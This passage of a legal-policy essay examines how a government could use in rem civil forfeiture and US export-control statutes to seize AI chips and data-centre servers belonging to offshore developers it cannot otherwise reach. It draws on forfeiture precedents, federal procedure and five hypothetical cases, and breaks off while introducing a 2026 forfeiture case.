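# Seizing AI Chips and Data Centres When the Operator Is Offshore

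## Why act against hardware when the operator is out of reach

Civil forfeiture lets a government take ownership of property linked to an offence without first convicting the owner. The government brings the case against the property itself, so the defendant may be a ship, a car or a bundle of cash. Governments first used civil forfeiture against ships whose owners were abroad, and it still appeals to them largely because a court can act against property even when it has no power over the owner.

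Advanced AI may create a new use for seizing property when its operator is out of reach. AI systems run on specialised chips, many of which are subject to US export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive goods. A company can use chips located in another country. If it breaks an export or safety rule and local courts cannot reach it, a government might act against the hardware instead.

### Penalties that never arrive

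A fine or a criminal charge works only if the authorities can reach the company, its staff or its money. European privacy regulators have lacked that reach over Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial-recognition database from pictures on the internet. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €20 million and told it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. Guido Scorza, a commissioner at the authority, told a conference in 2025 that Italy had never collected the money and the data was still there, because no international convention obliges anyone to enforce an Italian decision against a US company, IAPP reported. France also fined Clearview €20 million, then fined it again in May 2023 for not paying, according to Fortune (2024). When the Dutch regulator also ruled against Clearview, the company's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable" and said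 Clearview had no place of business or customers in the EU, Biometric Update reported. By October 2025 the company had ignored about €100 million in European fines, by PPC Land's count, and the campaign group noyb had filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors.

The Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot made much the same argument in January 2025, telling the Garante (2025) that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and announced that it had blocked DeepSeek. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore remarked that the word "blocks" sounds optimistic in hindsight.

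In both disputes the regulator targeted the company. An offshore developer can be just as far out of reach and still depend on machines inside the regulator's country, because it can control AI chips over a network.

### Why chips make a better target than code

The case for acting on hardware comes from research on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues compare chips with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has downloaded an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting one copy leaves the rest untouched. A chip has a fixed capacity, so computing power that one user takes up is not available to another. Whoever holds the chip can shut everyone else out, most crudely by unplugging it. Inspectors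 can also count chips, and engineers can measure their performance.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists electricity metering and cloud providers' billing records among the monitoring methods that already work, at least for coarse detection, and adds that infrared imaging can detect heat from undeclared data centres.

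All this helps an investigator find a building, but it is much less help in proving what goes on inside. Investigators cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, as Ansari points out, and no published study gives the error rate of detection by power use. Some data centres may sit underground or inside other industrial sites, and Sastry and colleagues accept that even when a data centre is in plain view, outsiders cannot tell which models it hosts unless its owner keeps records and reports them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) links the present visibility of frontier projects to their need for many thousands of advanced chips, and warns that this could change. The think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that exporters and US Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export.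 Chips are easier to find and count than code, but a court will also want to know whose they are and how they were used.

### Judging a thing and judging a person

Lawyers call a proceeding against a person or company *in personam*. The court needs jurisdiction over that person, and its judgment can order them to pay or to stop. A proceeding *in rem* is against a thing and settles rights in it. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977) that the effect of such a proceeding "is limited to the property that supports jurisdiction", so the owner may lose the property but owes nothing more.

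In *Freeman v. Alderson* (1886), the US Supreme Court applied that limit even to court costs. Henry Alderson held title to a tract of land in Texas but lived outside the state. In 1858 a Texas court awarded half of the tract to two claimants, in a suit where Alderson never appeared and his only notice was a published one. The court also ordered him to pay $61.45 in costs, and the sheriff sold the other half of the tract to raise the money. The Supreme Court held that notice by publication could be enough to let the Texas court divide the land, but could not make an absent owner personally liable for the costs, so the sale was void.

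By the same logic, a court could use an in rem action to take AI hardware from an offshore developer, but not to fine the developer, jail its managers or order it to stop training a model elsewhere. The property must also have some connection with the claim. *Shaffer* concerned shares in a Delaware company that had nothing to do with the plaintiff's complaint, and the US Supreme Court held that their presence in Delaware did not give the state's courts power over the absent shareholders.

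The Department of Justice's *Types of Federal Forfeiture* describes criminal forfeiture as an action against a person (in personam). It requires a conviction, forms part of the sentence, and reaches only the defendant's own interest in the property. Civil forfeiture is an action against the property itself (in rem). Prosecutors need no conviction, but they must prove that the property was more likely than not linked to crime. The department says civil forfeiture can reach the property of "criminals located outside the United States", which a criminal case could not.

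Forfeiture also differs from a freeze and a seizure, though news reports often confuse the three. A freeze, which US sanctions law calls blocking, forbids anyone to move, use or deal in property but leaves ownership unchanged. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, explains that blocked property is frozen and "not seized", so the owner keeps title but needs the office's permission to exercise the ordinary powers of an owner. The rule covers physical goods as well as bank accounts. In a seizure, the authorities take control of the property but its ownership doesn't change, according to definitions from Turkey's Ministry of Treasury and Finance (2019). Only forfeiture changes the owner. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines it as the permanent loss of property through an order that transfers ownership to the state.

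Freezing, seizing and forfeiting property are different measures, but one often leads to another. A US civil forfeiture typically begins with a seizure warrant, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), and prosecutors applying for the warrant must explain how the property connects to particular crimes. A freeze on a rack of AI servers might leave the machines in place and the developer as their owner. A seizure would put them under an officer's control. After forfeiture, the government could sell, use or destroy them.

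### Who holds what in a data centre

A cluster of AI chips can involve more parties than a ship, which usually has an owner, a crew and perhaps a mortgage lender. Each party can have a different kind of right in the chips.

| Party | What it holds | Its hold over the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Title to the site | None, as a rule |
| Colocation company | The building, or a lease of it, with power, cooling and network connections | Houses and powers machines that belong to its customers |
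| Hardware owner | Legal title to the chips and servers | May sell, move or lease them |
| Lender | A security interest in the hardware | May repossess if the borrower defaults |
| Cloud provider | Hardware that it owns or leases | Runs the machines and sells time on them |
| Cloud tenant | A contract for capacity | Sends work to the machines and owns none of them |

In colocation, customers keep their own servers in a building that someone else owns and powers. *Operator* here means the company that decides what the hardware computes, whichever row of the table it appears in. In the most important cases, that company is the offshore AI developer.

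Sometimes one company plays nearly every role. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that Meta, Google and Amazon own their compute, but most AI developers rent theirs from cloud companies. The more these roles are split among different companies, the more likely it is that taking the chips hurts somebody other than the offender. Some of those bystanders face legal risks themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that US export enforcement now extends past manufacturers and exporters to freight forwarders, financial institutions and data centre operators.

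A government that needs to act quickly also has a reason to seize the servers rather than the data centre building. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023), the Supreme Court lets authorities seize movable property without prior notice or a hearing, but owners of real property are entitled to both before a seizure. Servers on a rack appear to be movable property, while the building is real property.

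### Five premises

The argument for enforcing AI rules in rem depends on five premises, and it fails in any case where one of them is false.

1. **A court may judge a thing without its owner.** Otherwise the developer's absence would end the case before it started.

2. **Some law makes this thing forfeitable.** Forfeiture is "a creature of statute", as the Congressional Research Service puts it, so a court cannot order it merely because the conduct was dangerous. Statutes may reach illegal goods, the proceeds of crime, and *facilitating property*, meaning property that someone used to commit an offence or make it easier. A smuggled chip and a lawfully bought chip that later does forbidden work may need different statutes.

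3. **The thing is within reach.** Officers have to find it and have lawful power over the place where it stands. If an absent owner has no property in the state, the US Supreme Court said in *Freeman*, "there is nothing upon which its tribunals can act".

4. **Other people's rights in the thing do not block the taking.** The main obstacle is the *innocent owner*, who did not know of the illegal use, or who did what one could reasonably expect to stop it on learning of it. By default the owner's innocence is irrelevant in a US civil forfeiture, but a statute can provide otherwise.

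5. **Taking the thing stops or deters the conduct.** A developer that loses a cluster may still have copies of its code and models, and money to rent chips elsewhere.

Unlike with the other premises, no judge has to rule on the last one. It depends on how quickly a developer could replace what it lost and whether the seizure would deter other developers. The seizure could therefore have no effect even if the government won every point in court.

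### Five test cases

Five invented cases, A to E, test these premises at different points. All of them involve the same operator, an AI developer that is headquartered abroad and has no office, staff or bank account in the United States. Its managers avoid countries that might extradite them. US authorities have good evidence that the developer is breaking a US rule or that someone has broken one on its behalf.

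In case A, a crate of AI servers sits at a US port, described in the paperwork as ordinary computer parts. The real buyer is the developer, which US export rules bar from receiving the chips, and the shipper is a shell company that has stopped answering its email. The chips have not yet been used. Prosecutors are concerned about similar smuggling. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment accusing three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to Chinese customers (FDD, *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026).

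Case B is a working cluster of several thousand chips in a colocation hall in Virginia. The developer owns the chips outright and pays the colocation company each month for space and power. The developer's engineers run the cluster from abroad. The alleged offence might be how the developer got the chips or what it computes on them.

Case C has the same hall, chips and engineers, but the hardware belongs to a finance company in New York, which bought it and leases it to the developer. The finance company checked that the developer could pay, but it did not ask what the machines would compute, and nobody told it.

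The developer in case D owns no hardware. It rents capacity from a US cloud provider, which has offices, staff and money in the country and complies with court orders. Other customers also use the provider's machines, and the developer's work may move between sets of chips. The developer's only assets in the United States are a contract, its stored files and perhaps some prepaid credit.

In case E, the cluster is in a third country, neither the United States nor the developer's home. US engineers designed the chips, but the building, power supply and police are all under the host country's jurisdiction, and the developer's conduct may be legal there. Chinese companies have been able to rent data centres abroad to get access to advanced chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. A 2026 opinion article in CyberScoop described a "shadow network"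 of data centres and fake products across Southeast Asia that a series of US indictments had exposed.

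## How a court can judge property without its owner

The developer in cases A to E can stay away from every American courtroom, which would defeat many lawsuits. But American courts have long dealt with absent owners by making the property the defendant, and they developed the rules for this mostly in cases about ships.

### Two brigs

In *The Palmyra* (1827), the US Supreme Court considered an armed brig that an American warship had captured in 1822 and sent to Charleston. The brig was sailing under a Spanish commission as a privateer, a private ship licensed to attack enemy shipping. Its papers described a 93-ton schooner under another captain, but the ship was a 160-ton brig. Its crew had also plundered two vessels. A federal law of 1819 let courts condemn (declare forfeit) any ship that had committed a "piratical aggression". The lawyer for the brig's claimants objected that no court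 had convicted anybody of piracy.

Justice Joseph Story replied for the Court that a conviction mattered in the old common-law forfeitures, where a felon lost his goods to the crown because of the verdict. Under revenue and admiralty law, he wrote, "the offence is attached primarily to the thing", so the case against a ship did not depend on any case against a person. He also noted that Congress had set no personal punishment for this kind of aggression, so if a conviction had to come first, no court could ever have condemned a ship under the law.

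The justices disagreed about whether the facts justified condemning the *Palmyra*, so the lower court's acquittal stood. They did agree that the captors had good grounds for suspicion, and they struck out $10,288.58 in damages that the lower court had awarded to the claimants.

Seventeen years later, in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), also known as *Harmony v. United States*, the Court did condemn a ship, and this time nobody disputed that the owners were innocent. The brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, carrying a cannon. Its captain, Joseph Nunez, began chasing and firing on other ships, for reasons the Court never worked out. He made one Portuguese captain pay twenty dollars for the shot he had fired at him. The crew complained to the American consul in Bahia, Brazil, where a US warship seized the brig.

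The owners, a New York firm called Peter Harmony and Co., claimed the ship and cargo in court, and the government admitted that they had never authorised any of this. They lost the ship because the 1819 law made no exception for innocent owners. They got the cargo back because the law mentioned only the vessel, and Story would not extend a penal statute to anything else.

The two decisions establish that the government needs neither a conviction nor a guilty owner. But somebody came forward to claim the ship in both cases, so they don't settle whether a court can proceed when the owner is absent. As the US Supreme Court later explained in *Shaffer v. Heitner*, courts used to think that a state had exclusive power over the property inside it, so an in rem case could go ahead wherever the owner was.

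### The guilty ship and the practical need

Story defended the result in the *Malek Adhel* in two ways. One treated the vessel itself as the offender. He quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had admitted in an earlier case that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that a ship does what its crew and master make it do. A lawyer could describe a chip in the same way, since it computes whatever its operator sends it. But this gives no reason to take the chip instead of suing the operator, because it would apply equally to a laptop whose owner lives within the court's jurisdiction.

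In *Shaffer*, the US Supreme Court also criticised the idea of judging property without judging its owner. It quoted the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that all proceedings "are really against persons", and said the fiction "supports an ancient form without substantial modern justification".

Story's other defence was practical. He wrote that necessity justified proceeding against the ship, because nothing else would be enough to stop such offences. The argument for seizing an offshore developer's hardware would have to rest on the same necessity, since the machines may be all that a court can reach.

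The argument from necessity is weaker, however, when the government has alternatives. If the developer opened a US subsidiary and put money in it, the government would have someone to sue and something to collect. In case D, the cloud provider already obeys court orders, so there is much less need to take its chips. Story's reasoning also was not limited to owners abroad, since the owners in his case, Peter Harmony and Co., were within easy reach in New York. He seems to have thought that courts could not keep captains and crews in check at sea unless the ship itself was at stake.

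### Justice Thomas and the overseas offender

Justice Clarence Thomas (2017), a critic of forfeiture, drew the clearest modern link between forfeiture and unreachable offenders in *Leonard v. Texas*. In 2013 a Texas police officer stopped James Leonard for a traffic offence and found a safe in the car containing $201,100. Leonard's mother, Lisa, said the money came from the sale of her house in Pennsylvania, and the safe did contain a bill of sale for a house there. The Texas courts nonetheless decided that the cash was more likely than not the proceeds of a drug sale or intended for one, and ordered its forfeiture. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Thomas agreed because she had not raised her constitutional arguments in the Texas courts, but he added a statement doubting that modern forfeiture is constitutional.

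In cases such as *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court has relied on history to exempt civil forfeiture from many of the usual protections. Justice Thomas replied that the historical practice was much narrower. Early forfeiture laws covered a few subjects, such as customs and piracy. They typically took the instruments of a crime, such as the ship that carried the goods, but not what the criminal bought with the profits. Courts could often justify proceeding in rem by necessity, because the person responsible was frequently overseas and "beyond the personal jurisdiction of United States courts".

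An offshore AI developer fits this older pattern better than the Leonards do.

| Feature of the older forfeitures | Cash in *Leonard* | Case A: smuggled chips | Case B: working cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs or piracy offence | No, drug sales | Close: an illegal export | Close for an export offence, not for a safety breach |
| Offender often overseas | No, police had stopped the driver | Yes | Yes |
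| Property was the illegal cargo or the instrument of the crime | Doubtful: proceeds, or money for a future sale | Yes, the cargo | Yes, if the offence lies in what the chips compute |

The embargo laws, which restricted trade by American ships, are an especially close precedent for export controls. Marshall made his remark about inanimate matter in a case under those laws, and Story listed embargo cases alongside smuggling in the *Malek Adhel* as ordinary occasions for forfeiture. No comparable history supports taking a machine because someone used it to train an AI model without the required safety tests. A government could still argue that the offender's absence makes forfeiture necessary here too, but it would be extending the old practice to a new subject.

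Thomas's statement sets no precedent, because he wrote only for himself and attached it to the Court's refusal to hear a case. Current law already allows forfeitures far outside the historical pattern, so prosecutors do not need to show that a seizure fits it. The pattern would matter if the Court later took up his invitation and limited forfeiture to its historical core. Seizures from offshore owners might then remain lawful even if roadside cash seizures did not.

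The history could also make the government's job harder. Thomas cites an 1835 case about another brig, the *Burdett*, in which the Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt before it would forfeit a ship for breaking a revenue law. That standard would protect foreign developers too, and it would be hard to meet where the evidence of what a cluster computed is circumstantial. Thomas also worries about the financial incentive to seize property. He notes that the Department of Justice's forfeiture fund took in $4.5 billion in 2014 and that the agencies that seize property often keep it. The same concern applies to AI chips, since a hall full of servers would be worth far more than the contents of the Leonards' safe.

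### Property as a lever

In a forfeiture, the dispute is about whether someone smuggled the property or used it to commit an offence. In some other lawsuits, the plaintiff concedes that the property belongs to the defendant and is unrelated to the dispute, but wants the court to take it as payment. The court's power to hear such a case is a form of *quasi in rem* jurisdiction.

The US Supreme Court used *Harris v. Balk* (1905) as its example in *Shaffer*. A Maryland man named Epstein had a claim against Balk, who lived in North Carolina. Harris, also from North Carolina, owed Balk money. When Harris happened to visit Maryland, Epstein got a court there to seize the debt, on the theory that a debt travels with the debtor. Harris then paid Epstein the money he owed Balk, even though the Maryland court had no power over Balk.

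*Shaffer* began when Heitner, who owned one share in Greyhound, the bus company, sued 28 of its current and former managers in Delaware. He claimed that their misconduct had exposed the company to an antitrust judgment of more than $13 million. The conduct had taken place in Oregon. At Heitner's request, the Delaware court froze about 82,000 Greyhound shares belonging to some of the managers, then worth roughly $1.2 million, to force them to come and defend themselves. None of the share certificates seems to have been in Delaware, but a state law treated all shares in Delaware companies as located there.

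The US Supreme Court held that if a state has too little connection with a person for its courts to hear a suit against them directly, the state cannot get the same result by seizing something they own. From then on, a state court relying on property had to meet the test that already applied to suits against people, which requires the defendant to have enough "minimum contacts" with the state to make the lawsuit fair.

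Forfeiture mostly passes that test. When the property is itself the source of the dispute, the Court wrote, the state where it is located would normally have jurisdiction. The owner will normally have expected that state's protection, and the records and witnesses are likely to be there. The same reasoning applies to the Virginia cluster in case B, because the developer chose the site and relies on Virginia's laws to protect its machines, and much of the evidence would be stored on them.

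Collecting a fine works differently. Suppose the developer trains a dangerous model in its home country without required safety tests, and a US agency wants to fine it $50 million. The developer also keeps servers in Virginia that run an unrelated online shop. Before the government can take those servers as payment, it needs a law that makes the conduct punishable and a judgment against the developer from a court with power over the developer.

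An offshore developer that runs thousands of chips in Virginia and pays a local company every month may well have enough contact with the state to be sued there over that activity. The court could then hold the developer personally liable, and the chips could be seized to pay the judgment. The US Supreme Court has said in a footnote that once a competent court has decided that someone owes a debt, there seems to be no unfairness in collecting it wherever they have property. The Court was discussing private debts, so a regulator with a foreign judgment for a fine may not get the same treatment.

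In another footnote, the Court left open whether property alone could be enough for jurisdiction when a plaintiff has no other court to go to. A US agency facing an offshore developer might argue that it is in that position. *Shaffer* also concerned state courts, which are bound by the Fourteenth Amendment. The Fifth Amendment's limits on federal courts may be looser.

Ships remain an exception to *Shaffer*. Joseph Kalo found in the *Tulane Law Review* that admiralty actions had escaped the decision "relatively unscathed", although a ship's presence in port is often the main or only reason for the court to hear the case. Rule B of the U.S. Code's *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions* still lets someone with a maritime claim attach the property of a defendant who is not in the district, but a data centre on land does not give rise to a maritime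 claim.

### From complaint to judgment

Those supplemental rules also set out the procedure for federal forfeiture cases, in Rule G (*Forfeiture Actions in Rem*). The general civil forfeiture statute, section 983 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, adds deadlines and a burden of proof. Case B shows how the steps would work, assuming for now that some statute makes the cluster forfeitable.

The government files a *verified* complaint, meaning that someone swears to it. The complaint must name the statute, describe the property, give its location, and include enough facts to support a reasonable belief that the government can prove its case at trial. The property becomes the defendant, so the case is named after it. In 2023 the District Court of the Virgin Islands issued an opinion in *United States v. One 1962 Aero Twin Commander 500B*, whose full title includes the aircraft's tail and serial numbers.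 A complaint against a cluster could list the serial numbers of its servers.

The government does not need all its evidence when it files the complaint. Under section 983 of the U.S. Code, a court may not dismiss the complaint because the evidence was inadequate at filing, and prosecutors may use what they find later. This would help a great deal in cases involving computing clusters, because power meters and heat cameras cannot show what a cluster is working on, and investigators might learn that only once they had the machines.

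**Arrest warrant.** A court takes control of the property through a warrant to "arrest" it. If the government already holds the goods, as it might with the crate in case A, a court clerk issues the warrant. If the servers are still running in the colocation hall, a judge must first find probable cause, unless a court order already restrains them. A marshal or another authorised person carries out the warrant.

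Different rules apply to the building. The government generally cannot seize real property before it wins the case. It starts by filing the complaint, posting a notice on the building and serving the owner. If the owner lives outside the United States and normal service fails, the U.S. Code allows constructive service, a substitute for handing the owner the papers.

**Notice.** In 1858, a Texas court divided Henry Alderson's land after giving notice only by publication. The Constitution now requires reasonable efforts to tell owners that their property is at stake, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Shaffer*. Rule G therefore usually requires the government to give notice in two ways. It must publish notice in a newspaper for three weeks or on an official website for at least 30 days, and it must send notice directly to anyone who appears, from the facts it knows, to have a possible claim.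 It may send the direct notice to the person's lawyer, and an email counts as sent when it goes out. A developer that knew about the case cannot later object that it never received direct notice.

In case B, that list would include the developer and probably the colocation company. In case A, the government still has to try to reach the people it can identify behind the shell company.

**Claim and answer.** Anyone with an interest in the servers may file a claim. The claim must identify the property and the claimant's interest in it, and the claimant must sign it under penalty of perjury. A direct notice must set a filing deadline at least 35 days after the government sends it. People who receive no direct notice generally have 60 days from the first day of publication on the official website. After filing a claim, the claimant has 21 days under Rule G to answer the complaint or move to dismiss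 it, though Section 983 gives 20 days for the answer. A claimant who wants to argue that the court has no power over the property must do so at this stage or lose the objection.

If someone contests the case, a judge decides it unless a party demands a jury. Under section 983 of the U.S. Code, the government must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the property is forfeitable. If it claims that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must also show a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime. Lawyers could dispute whether a cluster meets that test if it spent a week on an unlawful training run and the rest of the year on legitimate work.

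But section 983 has exceptions that matter for chips. It does not cover forfeitures under the customs laws, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which supports most US sanctions, or under a 1917 law on illegal exports. Falling outside section 983 does not settle what the burden of proof is. Under the U.S. Code's *Burden of proof in forfeiture proceedings*, once the government shows probable cause for a seizure under the import-duty laws, the claimant has to prove that the property should not be forfeited. Waxman, Robinson and Simotas (2000) explained in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that this rule applied more widely until a reform in 2000. The choice of statute can therefore decide who has to prove what a chip was for.

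If nobody files a claim and answer in time, the court enters a default and orders the forfeiture, according to *Responding to a Civil Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem*, a Florida defence lawyer's guide. This may be the most likely outcome when the developer is offshore. The burden of proof then matters little, because nobody contests the government's evidence. Where a statute allows nonjudicial forfeiture, an agency can send notices and, if no one claims the goods, declare them forfeited without going to a judge.

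If someone files a claim in a nonjudicial case under section 983, the government normally has 90 days to go to court, obtain an indictment that includes the forfeiture, or release the property. An owner who doesn't respond loses this chance to force the government to make its case in public by a deadline.

### What an offshore owner risks by appearing

An offshore developer can defend its hardware through an American lawyer. Its managers do not have to travel to the United States to file a claim, but someone has to sign it under penalty of perjury. A trial might be difficult to win if none of the managers will testify.

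The managers in *Shaffer* had faced a harsher choice. They could stay away and lose their shares, or defend the case and risk their other assets as well. The US Supreme Court explained that Delaware would not let them argue the merits unless they made a *general appearance*, which exposed them to personal liability for the full amount of the claim.

A claimant that contests a forfeiture can lose the chips in that case but not its other assets. Rule E(8) of the supplemental rules lets an owner expressly restrict its appearance to defending against the in rem claim, so that the appearance does not count as consent to other lawsuits. The rule refers to admiralty and maritime claims. Under the U.S. Code, the supplemental rules' references to in rem actions also cover similar statutory forfeitures, but a careful lawyer would still state the restriction in the first document filed.

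If the developer appears, it can also ask the court to reduce or cancel the forfeiture as an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment, which only a claimant can do. Under section 983 of the U.S. Code, it would have to prove that the loss was grossly disproportionate to the offence. That is hard to prove, but the argument could matter if the government tried to take several thousand chips over a minor paperwork violation.

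The direct penalty for a frivolous claim is small. If the government wins and the court finds the claim frivolous, the court may fine the claimant 10 per cent of the property's value, up to $5,000.

Having to disclose information is the more serious burden on a claimant. Rule G lets the government send a claimant written questions about who it is and how it is connected to the property, without asking the court's permission. The claimant has 21 days to answer or object. If the claimant moves to dismiss the case, the government can wait for those answers before responding. If the claimant refuses to answer, the court may strike out its claim, and must decide whether to do so before considering the motion to dismiss.

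Answering these questions is a nuisance for a company that bought its chips openly, but it could be ruinous for the shell company in case A. To claim the crate, the shell company would have to identify itself and state its interest in the servers under oath, and the government could then ask about the developer behind it. Prosecutors could use the answers to look for other shipments or to charge the people involved. If they bring charges, a claimant who stays abroad to avoid them may lose the right to be heard in the forfeiture case.

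## When export law makes a chip forfeitable

A court may have jurisdiction over an absent developer's chips, but it can forfeit them only if a statute allows it. The most promising statutes are in US export law. The main one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

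For AI chips, the technical test is mainly computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), which contains a BIS agent's affidavit in a smuggling case, gives the thresholds for exports to China. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, roughly the TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

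Export law makes a chip forfeitable because of what somebody did with it or planned to do with it. A chip above the export-control threshold is not itself contraband, and a company in Virginia can buy thousands of them without breaking any export rule.

### Cargo, tools, profits and payments

The simplest target is the illegal item itself, such as a crate of Nvidia H200 chips on its way to China without a licence.

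Hardware can also be facilitating property. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors checking a buyer's servers saw nonworking dummies because the real machines had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The dummies would count as facilitating property if they helped the smugglers, even though nobody smuggled the dummies themselves. Working chips could also count if a front company bought and ran a few to convince inspectors that it was a real customer.

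Chips can also be forfeitable as the proceeds of a crime. Suppose a smuggler sells one batch to a Chinese buyer and spends the profit on another batch, which he runs lawfully in Texas. The chips in Texas were never exported illegally, but the government can trace them to the crime.

The easiest category to overlook is property involved in money laundering. Under US law, laundering includes sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, even if the money was earned legally. If an offshore developer wires its own earnings to a front company in Florida to pay for chips it plans to smuggle out, the payment may be laundering, and prosecutors can argue that the chips were involved in it.

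### What each statute covers

Five federal statutes could apply to chips. Section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers export penalties, and section 4820 is titled *Enforcement*. Section 401 of Title 22 is in the chapter *Foreign Wars, War Materials, and Neutrality*. The other two statutes appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2026), from a case about military training equipment.

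| Statute | What the government can take | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 4819(d) | Illegal items, facilitating property and proceeds | Needs a conviction and reaches only the convicted person's property |
| 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(5) and (j) | Controlled items, and conveyances carrying illegal shipments | Commerce officers must seize the property first |
| 22 U.S.C. 401 | Illegal exports, and the vessels, vehicles or aircraft that carry them | The goods must be leaving the United States, have left it, or be meant to leave |
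| 19 U.S.C. 1595a(d) | Illegal exports, their proceeds or value, and facilitating property | Somebody must have sent goods out of the United States, or tried to |
| 18 U.S.C. 981 | Property involved in money laundering, and proceeds of listed crimes | Prosecutors must prove the laundering or trace the proceeds |

Section 4819 is the least useful against an offshore developer, because it requires a conviction, which the developer's managers can avoid by staying abroad. It also lets the government take only the convicted person's property. If a freight agent in case A were convicted, the government could take the truck he used if he owned it, but not a crate that belonged to the shell company.

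Section 4820 avoids this problem. Commerce officers may seize "items, in any form, that are subject to controls", as well as ships, trucks and other conveyances they believe are carrying illegal shipments. Whatever they seize is subject to forfeiture without a conviction.

These words cover the servers in a data centre but not the building. Export law uses "item" to mean a commodity, software or technology, and a building is none of these. It is not a conveyance either, because it does not carry goods. Subsection (j) refers to the forfeiture of seized property "real or personal", which would include buildings, but it applies only to property that officers have seized under (a), and (a) gives them no power to seize a building. To take the building, the government would have to convict its owner under section 4819, or use section 981 and show that the building was involved in money laundering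 or was bought with the proceeds of crime.

To seize a chip under section 4820, officers would need to connect it with a violation, because they have these powers only "to enforce" the Act. Read literally, the section might allow them to seize any controlled chip, but that reading goes too far, even though the requirement of an illegal shipment applies to the conveyances and not clearly to the items.

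It is also unclear how much subsection (j) adds. It makes seized property forfeitable "in accordance with applicable law". A claimant could argue that the government must find another statute that makes the property forfeitable. The government could reply that the phrase only tells it to follow the usual procedure. But the next paragraph of the statute already sets the procedure by pointing to section 981, which helps the claimant.

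Sections 401 and 1595a might also give the government the easier customs burden of proof, which would be a good reason to include one of them in a complaint. Section 401, the 1917 law on illegal exports, borrows customs procedures, and section 1595a is itself a customs law. Both also raise separate problems for innocent owners.

People can commit new offences involving a smuggled chip even after it has gone into use. Section 4819 forbids anyone to buy, store, use or finance an item subject to the EAR if they know that somebody has broken export rules in connection with it. A colocation company that learned its customer's servers had been smuggled might therefore be breaking the law by continuing to house them. But such an offence does not by itself make the chip forfeitable, and the government would still have to show that the chip falls under one of the five statutes.

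### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of them. The EAR apply to almost everything in the United States, so a chip's origin makes little difference while it is there. The harder case is a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler in Malaysia and then to China without entering the United States.

The *foreign direct product rule* is meant for such cases. It brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if two conditions hold:

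- The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology.
- The chip is going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule covers.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a version of the rule for advanced computing. Chipmakers depend so heavily on US design software and manufacturing tools that almost any advanced AI chip can meet the technology condition. The Export Control Reform Act supports this long reach because, as Fox notes, it lets the President control transfers of items under US jurisdiction "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons".

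This makes it illegal to send the chip from Malaysia to China without a required licence, but a US court may still be unable to forfeit it. Export law distinguishes between an export, which leaves the United States; a reexport, which moves between two foreign countries; and an in-country transfer, which changes the item's user or use within one foreign country. Several of the forfeiture statutes cover only exports. Section 401 covers goods leaving the United States, and section 1595a(d) covers merchandise "exported or sent from the United States". The federal smuggling offence, which prosecutors often need for a money-laundering or proceeds case under section 981, has the same limit. Even the part of section 4819 that deals with illegal items mentions only items "exported or intended to be exported".

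Section 4820 is the best remaining civil option. It covers items "subject to controls", and its wording on conveyances expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers. If a ship carrying the Malaysian servers stopped at a US port, Commerce officers could seize the servers and the government could try to forfeit them under subsection (j). The doubt about whether (j) alone is enough therefore matters most for chips that have never been in the United States before.

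If a chip leaves the United States first, the problem mostly disappears, because the original export may have been illegal and section 401 covers goods that "have been exported" illegally as well as those still on their way. The Treasury and others whom the President authorises can seize goods in either case. The Commerce Department has a separate power under the same section, but it covers only goods that someone is exporting or intends to export. An agency that found smuggled servers in a foreign port would therefore need to check whose power it was using.

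### Two containers from South Africa

In January 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Washington to order the forfeiture of two shipping containers that a South African company had built for China's military. The case, *United States v. Two Shipping Containers*, is the closest model for taking foreign-built hardware from a foreign company.

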